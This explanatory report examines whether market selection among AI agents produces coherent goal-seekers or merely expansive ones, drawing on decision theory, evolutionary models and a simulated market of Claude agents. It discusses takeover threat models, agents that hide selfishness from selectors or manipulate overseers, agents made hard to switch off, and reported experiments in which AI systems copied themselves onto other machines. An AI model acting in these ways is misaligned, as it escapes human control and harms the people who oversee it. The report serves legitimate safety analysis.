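# What depends on whether competitively selected AI agents are coherent or merely expansive

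## What "coherent" and "expansive" mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision. It answers customers, writes code, spends money and starts other programs. Companies compete to sell agents, and their customers keep, copy and extend the ones that serve them well. The agents that become common will therefore tend to be those that gain copies, resources and influence. It is much less clear whether each will pursue one goal very consistently or be a collection of habits that won business, with no single goal. The difference matters because most of the classic arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe assume a unified agent, and competition may not produce one.

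Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, set out the standard argument in three steps. Superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed. Their goals will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Systems with such goals would take control of the future, rapidly or by slowly accumulating power. Grace objects that the second step needs a special kind of goal-directedness. An agent that judges everything by one measure has a reason to control anything that gives it leverage over that measure, so even harmless-looking goals lead to conflict. Someone who wants all things to be red and someone who wants all things to be cubes could in principle share a universe of red cubes, but they will still fight over the energy needed to make them. The argument is much weaker for a system that only leans towards a goal in some circumstances, because such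 a system need not take every opportunity to advance it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, likewise note that the familiar scenario needs a system that has the wrong objective and remains a coherent optimizer over a long horizon.

### Coherence and the money pump

The textbook model of a unified agent is the expected utility maximizer. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) explains, such an agent gives every possible outcome a value, gives each outcome a probability for each action open to it, and always picks the action with the highest probability-weighted value:

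EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o)

Here a is an action, the sum runs over all outcomes o, and u is the utility function. Suppose an agent can either take a sure contract worth 10 units of utility or make a bid with an even chance of bringing 30 units or nothing. The contract has an expected utility of 10 and the bid has 15, so the agent bids. The agent is unified because the same function u governs this choice and every other choice it makes.

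John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can be described as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) restates them. The agent can compare any two gambles (completeness). If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z (transitivity). If it prefers X to Y, mixing each with the same chance of a third gamble doesn't change that preference (independence). No gamble is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else (continuity).

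The usual reason to expect an agent to meet these conditions is that an agent that doesn't can lose money for nothing. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes an academic choosing among three contracts: A, a full professorship at $5,000; B, an associate professorship at $5,500; and C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because the more prestigious post pays only slightly less each time, but prefers C to A, because the difference in pay is large. The academic starts with A. The dean offers C for a $20 bribe, then B for another $20, then A for another $20. The academic accepts each offer because it seems better than the current contract, and ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

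An academic who knows the dean's plan in advance can escape this version by reasoning backwards. After accepting B, the academic would pay to return to A, and would therefore end up with A and less money. C is better than that, so the academic stops at C. Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dean first offers to let the academic keep A permanently for $20. If the academic refuses, the dean offers B for free, and after a second refusal, C for free. An academic who refuses all three offers keeps A and pays nothing. At the last offer, the academic would take C over A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the academic would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A less $20 and B. The academic prefers A to B by more than $20, and so pays despite foreseeing every offer, because the preferences themselves are circular.

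Coherence in this formal sense is a weak property. AI Impacts notes that any history of behaviour is consistent with some utility function, such as one that rates that history above all others. A robot twitching on the floor might be maximizing the number of twitches. The risk arguments depend on a narrower sense, in which an agent is coherent if its choices across contexts and over time fit the pursuit of one stable, outcome-directed set of preferences. Coherence in this sense is a matter of degree. Grace observes that exact utility maximization is computationally intractable, so every physical system falls short of it somewhere.

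An agent can also fall short of the four conditions without being incoherent. Thornley distinguishes two ways of having no preference between two things. A person who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will switch as soon as someone adds a dollar to one of them. A person who cannot rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album may well remain undecided when the egg comes with an extra dollar. This second person has a gap in their preferences, which violates completeness and rules out expected utility maximization. They could lose a dollar by swapping the egg for the album and then the album for the same egg less a dollar, but their preferences don't force them to make both swaps. Thornley proposes preventing this with a simple policy of never choosing an option that ranks strictly below one already turned down. Gustafsson still thinks that rationality requires completeness.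 He argues that a choice should depend only on the options still ahead, whereas Thornley's policy also takes account of options now gone. Whichever of them is right about rationality, an agent that follows the policy acts on one stable, though incomplete, set of preferences, so it is coherent without being an expected utility maximizer.

### Where incoherence can sit

An AI can be incoherent at several levels, and evidence about one of them says little about the others.

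The lowest level is random variation. Language models choose their words partly by chance, so one model with one prompt can behave differently from run to run. Hägele and colleagues measured this by giving a fixed model the same task many times, usually at least thirty, and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the tendency to go wrong in the same way each time, and variance is the scatter between attempts. The paper defines error-incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, where every mistake is consistent, to 1, where every mistake is erratic. In one of the paper's transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, was asked about being disconnected and gave a different answer in nearly every sample. Coding answers were compared by which tests the program passed, so two quite different programs with the same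 results counted as consistent. This is sensible, since an agent can take varied routes to one fixed end. The method needs a known right answer, though, and it cannot show whether a model has a long-run goal of its own.

The same measure helps distinguish incoherence from incompetence. Suppose one model has a total error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, and another has a total error of 0.10, of which 0.08 is variance. The second model is much better, but its error-incoherence is 0.8, compared with 0.25 for the first. It fails less often but more erratically. An agent can also be coherent and incompetent, like a weak chess program that always plays to win but loses most of its games.

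A context-dependent model may reliably act on one goal when it negotiates with suppliers and on a conflicting goal when it talks to customers. Averaging over many attempts does not remove this conflict, because the wording of the prompt triggers it the same way each time. Similarly, when Hägele and colleagues pooled answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers pooled, but the bias did not change.

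Incoherence can also appear between copies of a model running at the same time. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) calls the copies of an agent a "lineage", such as the deployed instances of a model family or the successive versions of one agent configuration. It models them as following the same policy, though they may take different actions. Real copies also carry different instructions and memories, so two copies with identical weights can end up working against each other.

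An agent can also be temporally inconsistent, meaning that its goals change over time, for instance because a developer retrains the model or because the agent's stored notes build up. Gustafsson's academic does not have this problem, since his preferences stay fixed from the first offer to the last. AI Impacts gives the example of a company that cycles through three chief executives with different views, expanding into textiles one week and cutting everything outside its core business the next. The company can waste most of its effort this way even if none of the three is confused.

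Finally, AI systems can each be consistent while the population as a whole has no goal. Grace imagines a world in which some AI systems trade shares, some direct traffic, some try to win an election for the Democratic Party and some try to make Walmart as profitable as possible. An argument that treats AI systems as one actor therefore needs coherence across the population too, or at least a reason for the systems to cooperate.

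### Drives and reflexes in place of a goal

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022 to explain human values, offers one account of how a capable system could have different goals in different contexts rather than a single goal. *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* retells their main example, a baby who enjoys drinking juice. The baby first learns to grab a pouch within reach, then to move around in search of one, and later to form an idea of where one might be. Reward strengthens each step in the situations where it led to juice. The result is a "shard", a cluster of drives that becomes active in contexts like those in which it formed. A person has many shards, and no master list of values governs them. When several are active at once, each favors its own kind of plan. On this theory, for example, people who would wade into a pond to save a drowning child often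 give little to save a child far away because their drive to help developed around children they could see.

Many AI systems also learn partly by reinforcement, in which training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, so the same account might apply to them. Applying it to AI is an analogy, and the theory is still a hypothesis even for people, but it describes in some detail how a learner could become capable without acquiring a single overall goal.

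Grace reaches a similar conclusion by looking at behaviour. She calls any machine that pushes towards goals without being a utility maximizer a "pseudo-agent", and adds that people are pseudo-agents at best. She imagines a spectrum that starts with a thermostat, moves to a cleverer one that also controls the windows, and much further along includes a system that buys research and builds a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees. "Weak pseudo-agents" are systems that make some outcome much more likely while acting even less like maximizers than people do. Her example is a machine made of a huge number of "if X, then Y" rules, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". With enough well-chosen rules, it could reliably tidy a house or run someone's social media accounts, but it would not discover strange new ways to tidy a house, because nothing in it searches for them.

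The difference between these two pictures matters for judging risk. A weak pseudo-agent that follows rules does no planning, while a system with shards may plan very well and find routes that nobody foresaw to serve whichever drive is active. It just has no fixed way of trading one drive off against another. So an incoherent AI is not necessarily simple or harmless. It also may not stay incoherent, since an agent that notices conflicts among its drives may have reasons to remove them.

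### Expansiveness

An agent is coherent if its choices fit together, and expansive if its behaviour tends to increase its copies, resources or influence, whether or not it aims at this. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) compares aligned and self-directed AI by the number of copies each leaves, and treats alignment as a service to people that somewhat reduces an AI's replication. This comparison requires no assumption about what either kind of AI wants.

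The natural way to track expansion among rivals is by share. Biologists and economists use the replicator equation for this, which *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"* (2025) gives in its shortest form:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of type i in the population, fᵢ is its fitness, meaning its growth rate, and f̄ is the average fitness of all types, weighted by their shares. A type's share rises if it grows faster than the average and falls if it grows more slowly.

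Suppose a market has two types of agent. Type E holds 10% of the market, and the number of type E agents grows by 20% a quarter. Type S holds the other 90%, and its numbers stay level. Average growth is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0%, or 2%. The equation gives a change in type E's share of 0.1 × (0.20 − 0.02) = 0.018 in the first quarter, from 10% to about 11.8%. The ratio of E to S grows by 20% every quarter, so type E has half the market after three years and about 90% after six.

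A type can gain share even as it shrinks. If E shrank by 4% a quarter and S by 20%, the ratio between them would change exactly as before, and E would take over a shrinking market. Fitness can also vary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) derives the equation for players whose success depends on how many others use each strategy, and notes that it makes little difference at this level of abstraction whether the change is biological or cultural. For AI agents, what spreads might be model weights, a prompt or a way of working that one vendor borrows from another. Copies are easiest to count, followed by computing budgets and money, while influence over decisions is hard to quantify. The equation only changes the shares of types that already exist. It doesn't explain where new types come from or whether competition favours coherent ones.

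### Four combinations

Since the two properties are independent, an agent can have either, both or neither.

| | Expansive | Not expansive |
|---|---|---|
| **Coherent** | An agent that seeks as much computing power as it can get over the coming decades | A chess program that plays only to win the game in front of it, used by one club |
| **Not coherent** | A sales agent whose separate habits each win renewals | A household robot that tidies by fixed reflexes and that nobody has a reason to copy |

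The classic arguments concern the top left cell. The agent in the bottom left cell is merely expansive, meaning that it spreads without being coherent. The chess program shows why coherence alone need not lead to expansion. Grace points out that a player who cares most about winning a timed game should not spend that time gathering resources to improve their chess. Gaining power is only worthwhile if the agent's goal extends far enough into the future.

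Unlike its row, an agent's column depends on its surroundings. If millions of people installed the chess program, it would move to the left without any change in its code or aims. A coherent agent with a long-run goal that needs resources has its own reason to expand and will look for ways to do it. Other agents expand because people or other software copy what works for them. An observer cannot tell which is happening just from seeing an agent spread.

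### Two agents for hire

Two imaginary products illustrate the contrast. Firms rent agents by the month to handle sales, purchasing and customer support. Vendors see which agents their clients renew and build the next version from those. Both products are doing well.

The single-goal agent wants to gain control of as much computing power as possible over the next thirty years. It serves clients well because satisfied clients renew, and renewals bring it budget and access. It asks for more budget or starts copies of itself when doing so helps it reach its goal. It would accept a smaller budget this year if it expected this to bring more computing power in ten years.

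The habit bundle has no such goal. One early version of the agent happened to end its monthly reports with a request for more budget. Clients who agreed got better results and renewed more often, so the vendor kept the habit in later versions. Another version split large jobs among fresh copies of itself, which made delivery faster, so that habit spread too. A third offered a discount whenever a customer mentioned leaving, which kept open accounts that would otherwise have closed. Each habit responds to its own kind of situation, and nothing in the agent weighs one against another. In a single week it may press one client for an extra $1,000 and give away $1,500 of the same budget to keep a customer who brings in $800. This incoherence comes from context-dependence rather than random variation, since the agent does much the same thing each time it meets the same situation.

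In an ordinary month, the records of the two products would look alike, because both ask for budget, make copies and hold on to customers. If both grow by 20% a quarter, the replicator equation gives them the same curve, since fᵢ measures only how fast a type grows. They behave differently when something unusual happens. Suppose a client proposes to shut down half of an agent's copies now and give it a data centre in five years. The single-goal agent works out whether the trade would leave it with more computing power in the end, and accepts or refuses on that basis. The habit bundle has never encountered such an offer, so its answer depends on whether the wording sounds more like a budget discussion or like a customer about to leave.

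## What competition among AI agents selects for

The replicator equation describes how the shares of existing types change, but competition can keep reshaping AI agents only if new types keep appearing and pass on whatever made them successful. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the conditions for this in 1970, and *The Selfish Machine?* by Boudry and Friederich starts from them. Individuals must differ (variation), offspring must resemble their parents in ways that affect success (heredity), and individuals with different traits must survive and reproduce at different rates (differential propagation). These conditions don't require genes or living bodies, so a population of software agents that meets all three also undergoes selection.

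AI agents could meet the conditions for selection in ordinary commercial use. Developers and customers give agents different weights, prompts, tools and permissions. A developer usually builds a new version from an old one, or at least reuses the data and methods that worked before. Customers then renew some agents and drop others. A hypothetical agent made up of a bundle of habits could take shape this way.

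Heredity is the least secure of the three conditions. Animals mostly inherit traits from their parents, whereas companies borrow ideas from any competitor and sometimes redesign a system from scratch. Boudry and Friederich argue that selection weakens as this blurs the lines of descent. But a habit can still spread through borrowing. If rival vendors all copy the monthly request for more budget, the habit becomes more common even though no single lineage does. Borrowing may also tend to produce patchworks, since a vendor can take habits from several products without checking whether they serve a common goal.

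### From selection to selfishness

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks used Lewontin's conditions to argue that the most influential AI agents will probably act against human interests. His argument has five steps:

1. AI agents will vary, will inherit traits from earlier agents and will spread at different rates, so natural selection will apply to them.
2. Competition among companies and among armed forces will make this selection strong, because anyone who holds back an effective agent for safety's sake will lose ground to those who don't.
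3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits, meaning traits that help an individual spread at the expense of others.
4. The mechanisms that lead some animals to help others will not lead far more capable AI systems to help people.
5. The agents that come to dominate will therefore tend to be selfish, and if they are also more intelligent than people, people could lose control of their future.

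"Selfish" here describes the effect of a behaviour and implies no intention. Hendrycks gives the example of the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that, without any plan, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and becomes the fluke's next host. Something similar could happen with AI agents. If two agents do the same work, but one is easy to switch off and the other is tied into so many daily operations that removing it would be a nuisance, the second is more likely to be kept. An agent instructed "don't get caught breaking the law" also has more options than one instructed "don't break the law", so it will sometimes do better.

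The step about altruism relies on how helping evolves. Animals often help relatives because relatives carry many of the same genes. Biologists summarize this in Hamilton's rule, which says that selection favours helping when

r · b > c

where r is the relatedness of helper and recipient, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper. An AI system and a person share no ancestry, so r is about zero and no benefit to the person is large enough. Animals also help those who are likely to return the favour, but Hendrycks expects this to stop protecting people once AI systems gain little from dealing with them. He is more hopeful about incentives and institutions that people create on purpose.

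None of these five steps requires an agent to have a single goal. An agent may be hard to remove because its vendor's engineers found it convenient to connect it to everything. In Hendrycks's illustrative story, agents later manipulate their overseers to gain power, which does require planning. But selection for spreading doesn't by itself produce planning, let alone a single aim that unites an agent's plans. The argument therefore gives a direct reason to expect expansive agents, but at most an indirect reason to expect coherent ones.

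### Who does the selecting

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, since they vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. On this view, the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. A population is domesticated if people decide which of its members reproduce, and it goes feral if it regains that control. By this test AI is still domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop, approve and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild.

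Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. Breeders have also produced vicious fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control over which ones it copies. The reply to Hendrycks therefore shows only that when people do the selecting, the result depends on what they want.

What competition selects for also depends on what customers notice. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder pursues a chosen trait, from unconscious selection, in which people simply keep the individuals they like and change the breed without meaning to. Much of the market for AI agents would resemble unconscious selection. A client who renews a contract helps an agent to spread, but may not know which of its habits led them to renew. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that markets can produce outcomes nobody intended, but they deny that this makes market selection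 blind in the way natural selection is.

An intelligent agent might also work out the selection criteria and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that this assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. For selection to be the cause, each of many generations would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without developers noticing and selecting against the trait. This is a fair objection to selection as the source of selfishness, but they acknowledge that it doesn't rule out the danger if selfishness arises in some other way.

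They concede to Hendrycks that if AI systems copied themselves without human supervision, varied, and competed for computing time and money, selection could favour selfish and dominant systems, which could gravely endanger human societies. Even then, the selection might not be blind, since sufficiently intelligent systems could plan their own development.

### The 2026 exchange over evolvable AI

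In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw almost the same distinction as Boudry and Friederich. In their "breeder" scenarios, people decide what counts as fit and control reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from an open environment that nobody directs. They think that current methods are moving towards ecosystem scenarios, and that the comparison with dogs and cattle is too comforting.

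Their main reason is that developers select AI for cognitive ability, and humans' advantage in that ability made it possible to control animals in the first place. Farmers bred animals for milk or wool, which had no effect on the farmers' ability to control them. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release about the paper, adds that a replicator can do harm without intelligence, as the rabies virus does when it manipulates mammals. Müller and his co-authors also warn that imperfect control is self-defeating. Antibiotics that kill most bacteria leave the resistant ones to multiply, and attempts to delete self-copying software would likewise leave the copies best at escaping deletion.

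Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replied that people have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and that these programs now far surpass every grandmaster without being any harder to control. This shows that a system can become more skilled without developing a drive to dominate. The chess example is weaker evidence about agents for hire, because nobody selected chess programs for managing budgets, persuading customers or starting copies of themselves.

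Another disagreement is about how many breeders there are. Müller and his co-authors object that no single breeder is in charge, because anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. A developer may select for docility, and then a platform may select for engagement and a criminal for offensive ability. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, only with many breeders, as with medieval crops. He also argues that breeders with different tastes pull in different directions, which makes it less likely that all AI will converge on one dangerous type. But this applies only to traits on which the breeders disagree. If nearly all of them prefer agents that are cheap, fast and hard to stop using, they will push the population the same way without any coordination.

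The two sides also interpret the Darwin Gödel Machine differently. In this system, coding agents rewrite themselves, and the versions that pass tests become parents of further versions. Müller and his co-authors see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry notes that people chose the tests, two sets of programming problems, and that no agent reproduced outside the experiment.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, July 2026) adds that even careful breeding can fail. As AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them "phenotypically", by how they behave in tests, and tests easily miss rare failures. Simple statistics supports this point. An agent that passes 1,000 independent trials without a failure could still, at the usual 95% confidence level, have a true failure rate of about 0.3%, or about 3,000 failures in a million uses. The paper also cites experiments in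 which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or broke into other machines and installed copies there. It describes these results as an opening to the ecosystem scenario, not as evolution already under way.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, pointed out that dog breeders also judged animals by appearance and behaviour for thousands of years, without knowing any genetics. For him, the main question is what kind of goals AI systems have. He says evolved creatures have a coherent sense of self and drives that stay the same across contexts, whereas AI systems have narrow, context-dependent targets that involve no wish to survive. He thinks selection in the wild could give AI unified drives after millions of rounds, but that nothing people currently do will.

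The contrast overstates how unified evolved creatures are. Shard theory describes people as having many context-bound drives, and Heylighen's (2026) biological account in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* suggests much the same. It explains drives through what the psychologist Donald Campbell called "vicarious selectors". For example, an animal spits out a berry that tastes bitter. The taste stands in for natural selection, which would otherwise have removed animals that ate poisonous berries. The animal needs no concept of poison or fitness, only a reaction that correlated with survival in the past. Heylighen believes that selection has arranged such reactions into a value system directed at fitness, and that language models have nothing comparable because their goals come from users' prompts. But his example is a reflex tied to one kind of situation. Blind selection could produce an agent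 with many effective reflexes like this long before it produced one with anything like a single goal.

Boudry and his critics agree that nobody should release self-replicating AI agents. Boudry would expect an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, while Müller and his co-authors fear that AI could replace or dominate humans. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem until someone specifies measurable thresholds. The paper proposes assessing the whole system around a model for its capacity to evolve, instead of assessing only the model's abilities.

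### A lineage that grows by choosing at random

Competition can favor agents that are not rational, whoever does the selecting. In *The Origin of Behavior* (2011), Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo built a simple model in which agents that waste opportunities can beat agents that always make the best choice.

Each individual in the model lives for one generation, makes one choice and leaves offspring that inherit its tendency to choose one way or the other. Suppose the choice is between two nesting sites. An individual at the first site leaves three offspring if the sun shines and none if it rains, and the reverse is true at the second. The chance of sun is 75% in every generation, and everyone in the lineage experiences the same weather.

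An individual can expect 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 offspring at the sunny site and 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 at the rainy site. To maximize its expected number of offspring, it should always choose the sunny site. But if every member of a lineage does so, the lineage triples in each sunny generation and dies out the first time it rains.

Now let each member choose the sunny site with probability f. In a large lineage, about a share f of its members go there. The lineage multiplies by 3f when the sun shines and by 3(1 − f) when it rains. Its size after many generations is the product of all these factors. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so over a long period the lineage grows at a rate equal to the expected logarithm of the factor:

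growth(f) = 0.75 · log(3f) + 0.25 · log(3(1 − f))

The slope of this expression is 0.75/f − 0.25/(1 − f), which is zero at f = 0.75. Members of the fastest-growing lineage therefore go to the sunny site 75% of the time, the same as the chance of sun. Psychologists call this pattern probability matching and usually treat it as a mistake.

| Chance of choosing the sunny site | Expected offspring per individual | Long-run growth per generation |
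|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | × 1.50 |
| 75% | 1.875 | × 1.71 |
| 90% | 2.10 | × 1.56 |
| 100% | 2.25 | Extinct after the first rain |

Expected offspring keep rising down the table, but long-run growth peaks at 75%. Over ten generations, a founder that always chooses the sunny site has an expected 3,325 descendants, with a 5.6% chance of 59,049 and a 94.4% chance of none. A lineage that matches the odds and grows at its long-run rate would grow from one founder to about 210 descendants.

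Each individual's own choice has to be random. If three quarters of a population always chose the sunny site, one quarter always chose the other, and their offspring copied them exactly, rain would wipe out the first group and sun would wipe out the second. A lineage survives because every member can produce offspring that go either way. An observer would reasonably call an individual irrational for going to the worse site, and identical individuals inconsistent for choosing differently, but both features help the lineage grow.

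A single event, such as a change in the law or the discovery of a security flaw, could affect every copy of an AI agent at once. If every copy of a purchasing agent relies on the cheapest supplier, for example, each copy looks well run until that supplier fails. An agent whose copies sometimes pay more to use another supplier would look less rational in an ordinary month, but it might be the only agent left after the failure.

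Selection favours random choice here because the same weather affects the whole lineage at once. If each individual had its own independent weather, good and bad luck would average out across the lineage in every generation. Growth would then depend on expected offspring, and selection would favour always choosing the sunny site.

The winning lineage behaves as if it were maximizing the expected logarithm of its growth, which has the same form as the expected utility in the textbook model. This counts against concluding that selection favours irrationality, though the maximizer is the lineage rather than the individual. Some utility function trivially fits any behaviour, but this description is more informative because it specifies a particular function and yields predictions. Still, a lineage that fits it need not contain any agent that pursues growth. Its members could simply act at random,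 or they could be planners that all care about the lineage's size, understand the weather and deliberately randomize. The two lineages would grow equally fast, so growth alone gives no reason to expect planners.

### Circular choices and surviving investors

Competition may not eliminate circular preferences like those of Gustafsson's academic, though they seem a better candidate for elimination than random choice. Random choice is a mild departure from the textbook model, while circular preferences can cost an agent money for nothing. But Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer, in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (2007), showed with a model that an animal can violate transitivity because its choices maximize fitness. The best choice depends on the animal's state, such as its energy reserves, and the options around it can affect that state.

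A simplified example, made up for this report, shows how circumstances can make choices look circular. An animal finds a different pair of foods in each of three seasons. In summer it finds roots and ripe berries, and the berries are better. In autumn it finds roots and fish, and the roots are better. In spring it finds fish and unripe berries, and the fish are better. If the animal always eats the better food, it chooses berries over roots, roots over fish, and fish over berries. These choices look circular to anyone who records only the names of the foods.

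The animal's choices are no longer circular if the observer counts spring berries and summer berries as different options, and they then all serve one end. This weakens the case as an example of incoherence, but it also shows why agents are hard to judge from outside. A purchasing agent with circular choices might be confused, or might be responding sensibly to something the observer did not record. It can also be exploited if it reacts the same way to circumstances that differ. An animal that used the pairing as its cue for the season would choose wrongly whenever someone offered it spring berries beside roots. Natural selection would remove such an animal only if that happened often enough.

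In financial markets, people look for such mistakes and profit from them, so we might expect markets to select more strictly. *Evolution and Market Behavior* (Lawrence Blume and David Easley, 1992) models investors who divide their wealth among assets that pay off in different circumstances. Those who choose well control a growing share of the market. Among investors who save at the same rate, the market comes to be controlled by those who invest as if they had accurate beliefs and were maximizing the expected logarithm of their wealth.

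The earlier numbers carry over. Suppose two investors each divide their money between an asset that pays only in sun and another that pays only in rain. One puts 75% into the sun asset and the other 50%. Their wealth relative to each other changes by 0.75/0.50 after sun and by 0.25/0.50 after rain. On average the logarithm of the ratio rises by

0.75 · log(1.5) + 0.25 · log(0.5) ≈ 0.13

per round, so the first investor gains about 14% on the second in each round. The prices of the assets don't matter for this comparison, since both investors pay them.

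This result favours one particular kind of maximizer. Coherence is not enough to survive, because an investor who consistently maximizes expected wealth would put everything into the sun asset and be ruined by the first rain. Coherence is not necessary either, because an investor who always puts 75% into sun and 25% into rain out of habit, without understanding why, does as well as one who calculates the split. Blume and Easley found more generally that a rational investor could lose out to one who followed a rule with no rational justification.

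*If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) reached a conclusion more favourable to rational investors. Its model lets investors choose how much to save and assumes that they can trade on every possible event. If the investors are equally patient and the economy's total resources stay within bounds, those with accurate beliefs survive whatever their attitude to risk, and those with less accurate beliefs vanish. This result can fail when investors cannot trade on every event. It also assumes that every investor already maximizes expected utility, so it leaves open how coherent investors would fare against agents with no consistent preferences.

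Selection also works differently for AI agents for hire. A trader who makes bad bets loses money directly, but a sales agent with conflicting habits loses out only if its clients notice the harm or a competitor exploits those habits. Coherence could still help agents compete, for instance in long projects, but neither the biological nor the financial results establish that selection will generally produce it.

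### An artificial market for arithmetic

These models predict what selection could do to simple creatures and investors. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of selection on AI agents. They set up small markets in which 20 agents answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. In each round, every agent received the same question, which combined two products of five-digit numbers. All the agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended reasoning switched off. They differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task.

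Each agent started with 1,000 units and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market charged a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. The other had no fines but charged one unit for every token, or piece of a word, that the agent wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the same model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The new agent started with the rewritten prompt and 1,000 units.

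This setup meets Lewontin's conditions by design. However, nobody told the agents the payment rule or that they could go bankrupt, and they had no memory or feedback. The model that rewrote the prompts was not given the rules either. The agents therefore could not plan for the market they were in.

The researchers also ran a neutral control without payments or bankruptcies. In each round, rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts replaced two randomly chosen agents. They ran each of the three conditions ten times, for a total of 15,000 answers and 1,751 evolved prompts.

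| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral control | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy rose in the market that fined mistakes, and token use fell in the market that charged for tokens. The payment rules explain both changes. An agent that pays fines must be right at least 80% of the time to avoid losing money on average, since 100 − 500 × 0.2 = 0. At the starting accuracy of 37%, the average agent lost 215 units a round.

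The collapse in accuracy is more striking because the market that charged for tokens neither rewarded nor penalized accuracy. Agents that worked through a problem in writing were more often right but used more tokens. Token use and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82 across all the evolved agents, and the correlation was about as strong in the neutral control. Selection against long answers therefore also removed careful answers. By the end, prompts contained instructions such as "Silence is mandatory".

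The Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary theory, shows how this happens:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w · Δz)/w̄

Here z is a trait such as accuracy, w is the number of copies an agent leaves, and bars mark averages. The first term is the effect of selection, which depends only on whether agents with more of the trait leave more copies, whatever the reason. The second term is the effect of changes that arise in copying, where Δz is the difference between a copy and its parent. Suppose half the agents write little and are right 10% of the time, and half write a lot and are right 90% of the time. If the first half leave 1.2 copies each and the second half 0.8, average accuracy falls from 50% to 42% in one step, even though nobody rewarded wrong answers.

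The neutral control measures the second term. Without any selection, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, this rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.117 after correction for multiple tests), but the model may tend to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. Some of the improvement in the market with fines may therefore have come from rewriting. Accuracy in that market ended significantly higher than in the control, at 94% against 67%, but token use did not. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore attribute three of the four changes in the two markets to selection, excluding the rise in token use. The fall in accuracy to 10% in the other market is the clearest result, because accuracy rose in the control.

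Family trees show how strong the selection was. Where agents paid for tokens, descendants of a single founding agent made up an average of 93% of the final population, and in eight of the ten runs they made up all of it. The leading family averaged 47% in the market with fines and 32% in the control. Agents that paid for tokens still used an average of 160 in the last round and earned only 100, so they were losing about 60 units a round and had spread because others lost money faster.

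The experiment bears directly on the dispute about domestication, because the researchers wrote the payment rules and fully controlled reproduction, which makes it breeding in Boudry's sense. Even so, a payment rule aimed at one trait greatly changed another. This did not surprise the researchers, who chose arithmetic knowing that models do better when they show their work. But a company that pays for speed or customer satisfaction may not know which other traits it is also selecting for. Real customers would stop using a calculator that is wrong nine times out of ten, but they cannot check every kind of work so easily.

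The experiment provides almost no evidence about coherence. Each agent performed one kind of task, one question at a time, and had no memory. It never had to choose between two aims or keep to a plan, so its behaviour could not reveal whether it had stable preferences. The agents' spread is a small real example of expansion without intent, but the researchers did all the copying. The agents could not see their balances, buy computing power, ask for a larger budget or win customers from one another, so selection had no resource-seeking behaviour to act on. Testing for that would require agents with memory and several kinds of work, in a market where they could spend what they earned.

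## How far each kind of agent can be predicted

In the artificial market that charged for tokens, anyone who knew the payment rule could have guessed that answers would get shorter, but not what a particular agent would write next. People need different predictions for different purposes. A client mostly wants to know an agent's next action. Someone worried about a catastrophe cares more about the outcome the agent steers towards than the route it takes. A regulator may want to know which types of agent will be common in a few years.

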